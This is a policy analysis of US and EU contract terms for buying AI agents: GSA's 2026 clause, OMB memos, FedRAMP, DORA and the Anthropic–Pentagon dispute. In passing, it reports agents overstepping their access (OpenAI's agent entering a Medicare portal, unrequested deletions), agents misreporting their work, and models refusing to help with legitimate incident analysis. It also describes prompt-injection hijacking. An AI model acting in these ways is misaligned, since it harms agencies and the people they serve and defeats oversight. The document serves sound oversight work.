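The clause also sets deadlines for telling the government about changes and incidents. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) gives most of them, and FedScoop reports the seven-day deadline.

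| Event | When the contractor must give notice |
|---|---|
| Material change, such as adding or replacing a model | 30 days before the change |
| A model provider retires a model | 5 business days after the provider's notice |
| A change that materially weakens safeguards or accuracy, or increases bias | Within 7 days |
| Material violation of the clause | 72 hours after actual knowledge |
| Incident affecting government data in the model | 72 hours after discovery, then daily updates |

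Thirty days' notice is useful but short, because the 3,000 clean drafts that the benefits office needs to make a 0.1% error rate implausible would take six weeks. The office also needs access to the new model before the switch so that it can run the test. The March draft asked contractors to make reasonable efforts to offer 30 days of parallel access to a major new version and 15 days for a minor one. The final clause requires the contractor to make best efforts to provide access to a model's successor when the provider retires the model.

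The seven-day deadline lets a vendor give notice after the change. In the March draft, the period started only when the contractor identified the problem. The benefits agent answers 400 messages a day, so it could answer 2,000 with weakened safeguards in one working week. An office that cannot accept this should require the vendor to keep the old version running until the office approves the new one.

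The 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents has a similar limit, because it starts only when an incident is discovered. OpenAI took nearly two months to discover that its agent had entered the Australian Medicare portal. According to Mondaq (2026), the clause also covers only incidents that may affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of government data. If a product the agency uses wipes another customer's database, the contractor does not have to warn the agency, though the agency would want to know that day.

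Some harmful actions by an agent may also not count as "incidents". The March draft used the definition in federal security law, which centres on harm to information "without lawful authority" and on breaches of security policy. Deleting the wrong logs with a valid permission might not meet that definition. An order can settle this by defining any unrequested deletion, disclosure or payment as an incident.

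### Data, subcontractors and the right to suspend

The contractor must keep government data at agreed premises or on authorised cloud services, unless the contracting officer consents in writing to another arrangement. It must separate the data from other customers' data, and it may not train models on the data without authorisation. When the contract ends, the contractor must delete the data, including copies in indexes, caches and backups.

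These terms mainly restrict what the contractor does with data. If an agent emails a claimant's file to a stranger through the agency's own mail server, the contractor may not have broken any of them.

Deletion can also conflict with record-keeping, because an agent's log may be a federal record. Legal 500 advises contractors to discuss retention with the agency in advance. It is also unclear who owns the log. The March draft defined government data to include logs and any action the system produced, but Mondaq reports that the final definition of outputs excludes metadata and logs. A log that reveals how an agency works may still be protected, because the clause separately defines such records as "government usage context". An agency should specify in the order who owns the log and keep its own copy.

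Contractors must maximise their use of systems developed, managed and operated in the US. After due diligence, they must also disclose whether anyone has modified the model in response to a foreign government's request or requirements. These rules help an agency judge who could influence a model, but they do not show how the model behaves, and an attacker can also hijack an agent built on an American model.

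The clause relies on flow-down, which requires the main contractor to pass contract terms on to its subcontractors. Under the final version, the terms flow down to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy or operate the AI and handle government data in doing so. Suppose the benefits office buys its agent from a software company, which uses a model hosted by a cloud company. The terms apply to the cloud company because it handles claimants' messages, but they may not reach the developer that trained the model, since it may never receive a message. That developer decides when to retire the model and probably has the best information on how often attackers hijack it.

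The main contractor remains responsible for carrying out the clause, but it need only make "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors. It can show those efforts with the subcontractors' signed statements and existing audit reports. A buyer should therefore ask which of the statements are supported by tests.

The government may also suspend use of the model "at any time". Earlier drafts tied suspension to unresolved performance issues. The new wording suits agents better because it lets an official stop one while the evidence is still unclear. OpenAI's staff failed to do this before the Hugging Face intrusion. Exercising the right to suspend does not itself revoke an agent's credentials, so the agency also needs the technical means to stop it.

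### How the drafts changed

GSA published its first draft in March 2026 and a second in June, and it took public comments on both.

| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Any contract for AI capabilities | A language model processes government data | A language model is a material feature and handles government data directly |
| Foreign AI | Ban, including on components | Preference for US systems | Preference for US systems |
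| Supply chain | Contractor answers for every AI provider | Separate terms for four roles | Terms follow government data |
| Incidents | Any confirmed or suspected incident | Incidents at any company handling government data | Incidents that may affect government data |
| Political neutrality | "Unbiased AI principles" | More detailed version of the principles | Reasonable efforts towards accuracy and objectivity |
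| Suspension | Until performance issues are fixed | Until performance issues are fixed | At any time |

The March draft also barred AI systems from refusing a request because of the vendor's "discretionary policies". GSA had removed this term by June, according to Mondaq's *GSA Seeks Comment On Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026). The term would have been risky for agents because a model's refusal to write attack code is arguably a discretionary policy, and that refusal may be the last obstacle once an attacker has hijacked the agent.

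Industry's main complaint was that contractors lack control over the models they supply. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) argued that most contractors only use or integrate another company's model. They therefore cannot stop the provider's staff from reviewing content, guarantee that the model is neutral, or force the provider to disclose its intermediate steps. The Coalition wanted protection from liability when a provider refuses to cooperate. In its comments on the March draft, it had also warned that heavy burdens could drive companies out of the market and leave the government less secure.

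The contractors' association PSC (2026) called the June flow-down terms unworkable for developers of open-weight models, who publish a model and may have no contract with the people who use it. Nvidia argued that duties should follow the data rather than a model's authorship, and GSA largely adopted that approach. Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule.

The argument about control is partly right. A small integrator cannot make a large AI company disclose its plans, and a contract that requires this would only make the integrator sign a promise it cannot keep. But if the integrator cannot find out when the model will change, the agency cannot either, and the Coalition's proposal would leave the agency to bear the resulting loss. A better compromise is to make each bidder list the promises its model provider refuses to make. The agency can then reduce the agent's permissions, choose another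 bidder, or proceed knowing which promises are missing.

The final clause still overrides conflicting commercial agreements, and Mondaq expects industry to keep opposing that override. It is valuable in contracts for agents because a vendor's standard terms may forbid customers from attacking the product to test it.

Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, quotes Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil society group, who called the final terms a significant improvement but thought officials could still use them to put political pressure on a vendor. The government keeps the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said the phrase could mean very different things to different people. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, welcomed the removal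 of most of the "unbiased AI" language and the clearer definition of protected data.

### What the clause leaves out for agents

GSA wrote the clause mainly to protect data passing through a language model, but an agent can obey every data rule and still cause serious harm, for example by disabling the wrong staff accounts.

The clause does not list actions that an agent may never take or actions that need approval. The omission is partly reasonable, since the right limits differ between a benefits office and a power station. But an agency that signs the clause and adds nothing has no contractual limit on what the agent does to its systems, and no promise that the vendor enforces limits in ordinary code, outside the model.

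The clause also does not require vendors to measure how often attackers can hijack the product. The government may run its own automated assessments of safety and "other factors", which is broad enough to cover prompt injection. That right is worth using, but an automated set of known attacks will understate the risk because it leaves out the adapted attacks that succeeded far more often in CAISI's tests. An order should allow human testers to attack a copy of the product and require the vendor to hand over its own test results.

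Liability is the largest gap. If the government terminates an order for cause, the contractor may have to pay for removing the system, up to 25% of the order's value. That cap does not apply to damage the agent has done. The clause supplements the government's standard terms for commercial products, which generally free a contractor from liability for consequential damages caused by defects in goods the government has accepted, unless the contractor gave an express warranty. If an agent reveals a claimant's new address to a violent former partner, the agency would probably have to pay to move the claimant to safety.

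Vendors can fairly object that the buyer decides which permissions an agent receives. A contract can divide liability for losses by cause, which gives each side a reason to fix the part it controls. The vendor would pay if the product failed to enforce a limit the vendor had promised, or if the vendor changed the model without notice. The agency would bear the loss if the agent misused a permission that the agency had granted and the vendor had not promised to restrict.

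### Three White House memos

OMB's purchasing requirements apply more widely than GSA's clause. Memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), covers most AI purchases by executive agencies. It directs agencies to include contract terms on data ownership, protection against dependence on one vendor, and regular monitoring. Vendors may not use an agency's non-public data to train commercial models without explicit consent, and vendors of high-impact AI must support the safeguards in M-25-21.

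The memo also tells agencies to require notice before a vendor adds new AI features to a product. This matters for agents because a vendor could add one to software that an agency approved years ago. The notice should trigger a new review, and the feature should stay off until the review is complete.

M-26-04, a December 2025 memo, concerns accuracy and political neutrality in language models. Agencies must obtain a vendor's acceptable use policy, a document describing the model or system, instructions for users, and a way to report bad outputs. The memo does not specifically require information about hijacking, but a good system document may include it, as OpenAI's does for GPT-6 Astra by giving a hijacking estimate. That estimate comes from OpenAI's tests of its own model and may not apply to a reseller's agent, which may use different instructions and tools.

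OMB memorandum M-26-05, from January 2026, withdrew a government-wide requirement for suppliers to sign a standard statement about secure development and left each agency to decide what assurance it needs. Agencies may still ask for the statement and for a list of the software's components. Such a list is useful for an agent but goes out of date quickly, because the agent may load new packages while it works. A buyer should ask for a list of the components in the running service and a rule that only approved packages can load.

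### What FedRAMP authorisation covers

Vendors often answer security questions by pointing to the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which reviews cloud services so that agencies can reuse one assessment. The review includes encryption, server access, vulnerability handling and continuous monitoring. An agency would struggle to check these by itself, so the authorisation saves it work.

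FedRAMP does not certify that an agent will resist a malicious email, answer accurately or stay within its task. It also cannot cover the permissions that an agency grants after buying the product. An attacker could get the benefits agent to send out another person's file even while every server control is working correctly. FedRAMP's traditional requirements come from the NIST catalogue, whose overlays for agents are still unfinished. Each agency must still issue its own Authorization to Operate.

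A buyer should also check which product the authorisation covers, because an authorisation for a cloud platform does not automatically cover an agent that another company runs on it. In August 2025, AI companies were selling to agencies through Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud platforms while waiting for their own accreditation, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use*.

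### Terms for European banks and other public buyers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to financial firms since January 2025 and sets minimum terms for their contracts with technology suppliers. Its definition of technology services is broad enough to cover a hosted AI model. Every contract must describe the service, state where the supplier processes data, provide for the return of data, and set termination rights. The supplier must also help when an incident affects the service.

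DORA requires more if the service supports a critical or important function, such as payments. The contract must then include:

- measurable performance targets
- notice of any development that could materially affect the service
- rights of access, inspection and audit for the bank and its supervisors
- the supplier's participation in the bank's advanced penetration tests, where the bank has to run them
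- an exit plan with a transition period

DORA's contract terms are stronger than GSA's on inspection and testing. A bank could set a target for unauthorised payment attempts and include prompt injection in a penetration test, though DORA does not require either by name. An auditor who inspects a data centre learns little about how a model responds to a deceptive invoice, and large AI companies may resist individual audits. A bank that cannot get the required terms should not use the service for a critical function. This restriction gives it a firmer negotiating position than most buyers have.

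Australia's Digital Transformation Agency publishes model contract clauses on AI that government buyers can adapt. There are separate clauses for suppliers that deliver an AI system and suppliers that use AI while providing another service. The second group matters because a company hired to maintain an agency's network might use its own AI agent with administrator access. GSA's clause might not cover that agent if the agency is buying maintenance rather than AI. An agency should require such a contractor to get approval before connecting an agent to the network.

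The European Commission's community of public buyers also published model clauses in 2025. They follow the AI Act's requirements on logs, human oversight and cyber security but don't cover liability, so a buyer who attaches them still has to set out elsewhere in the contract who pays for an agent's mistakes.

### The dispute over Anthropic's limits on use

Vendors also decide what their models will refuse to do, and in 2026 a dispute about this reached the US courts. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). After negotiations failed, the Pentagon designated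 Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws in March 2026, which allowed it to keep Claude out of its contractors' work. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* describes the dispute as background to GSA's March draft, which bans refusals.

The Pentagon was concerned that a model might refuse to cooperate during an operation and cost lives. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the government cited as evidence Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's assertion that a potential operation would violate its terms of use. On this view, the law and elected officials should set the limits on military action, and a supplier should not be able to add its own.

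Anthropic argued that the designation was arbitrary, exceeded the Pentagon's authority and violated the company's rights to free speech and due process. It also argued that the relevant law requires malicious intent by the supplier, and that the Pentagon had less drastic options. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic later resolved the refusals the court cited, and that the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment.

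The courts reached different results under the two laws. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August a federal judge in California found one designation invalid and called it "unlawful retaliation". On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other 2–1. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers "any person". The Washington majority held that Anthropic's training methods could constrain military operations even if the company had no access to the model after deployment. The dissenting judge thought that the law also required malicious intent.

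The California injunction and the designation that the appeals court upheld both remain in place. In mid-November, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported that Anthropic had challenged the appeals court's ruling. According to Mondaq, contractors do not have to remove Claude until a Pentagon contracting officer tells them to in writing, but National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises defence contractors to treat the order as an active requirement.

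The rulings settle what two statutes allow, but not whether vendors should set limits on use. Both sides have a reasonable point. A buyer needs to know that a tool will work when lives depend on it, but a vendor that knows its model's weaknesses may have good grounds for keeping it out of some uses. A government that dislikes the terms can usually buy from someone else.

A hospital or utility faces a smaller version of the same problem. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the logs of an attack on its systems, commercial models refused to help. A buyer should get the vendor's list of prohibited uses before signing, test for refusals on its own tasks and require notice before the list changes. It also needs a way to keep working without the model, since a vendor or government can withdraw it at short notice.

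### Conditions for buying an agent

Each condition below responds to a weakness in an assessor's evidence. "Rule" means GSA's clause or DORA already requires the condition for some purchases, and "proposal" means neither does.

| Condition | Weakness in the evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The contract names the model version, and the vendor gives 30 days' notice of a new one. The buyer can test it before the switch. | A trial applies only to the version tested. | Notice: rule (GSA). Testing before every switch: proposal. |
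| The vendor hands over its hijacking results, with the number of attempts, the setting, and who wrote the attacks and when. | Published rates mostly come from known attacks in another setup. | Proposal. |
| The buyer's testers may attack a copy of the product and adapt their attacks. | Vendors choose which tests to publish. | Right to assess: rule (GSA; DORA for some banks). Adaptive attacks on any agent: proposal. |
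| The buyer owns a full log of the agent's actions, including blocked attempts, which the agent cannot alter. | Agents can misreport their work, and summaries can omit steps. | Summary of recorded steps: rule (GSA). Full log: proposal. |
| The vendor reports serious incidents with the same product or model at other customers and in its own tests. | Public incident reports depend on what companies choose to disclose. | Incidents affecting the buyer's data: rule (GSA). Others: proposal. |
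| Code outside the model blocks forbidden actions and holds listed ones for approval. The buyer controls both lists. | Models misread instructions, and reviewers miss bad requests. | Proposal. |
| The buyer can stop the agent and revoke its credentials within an agreed time, and the vendor takes part in a rehearsal. | Surveys ask staff whether they could stop an agent but do not test it. | Right to suspend: rule (GSA). Time limit and rehearsal: proposal. |
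| The vendor pays for harm if the product fails to enforce a promised limit. | Nobody has a failure rate good enough to price the risk. | Proposal. |
| The buyer can export its data and has a tested way to work without the agent. | Tests do not show how long the model will remain available. | Export: rule (GSA). Exit plan: rule (DORA, critical functions). Tested fallback for other buyers: proposal. |

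A small hospital will probably not persuade a large vendor to accept all nine conditions. It should ask first for notice of model changes and for hijacking results, because it has no other reliable way to get them. It can partly replace the other conditions itself, for example by giving the agent read-only access, keeping its own logs and holding a backup that the agent's credentials cannot reach. If the vendor won't even give notice of model changes, the hospital should limit the agent to tasks where an untested model could do little harm.
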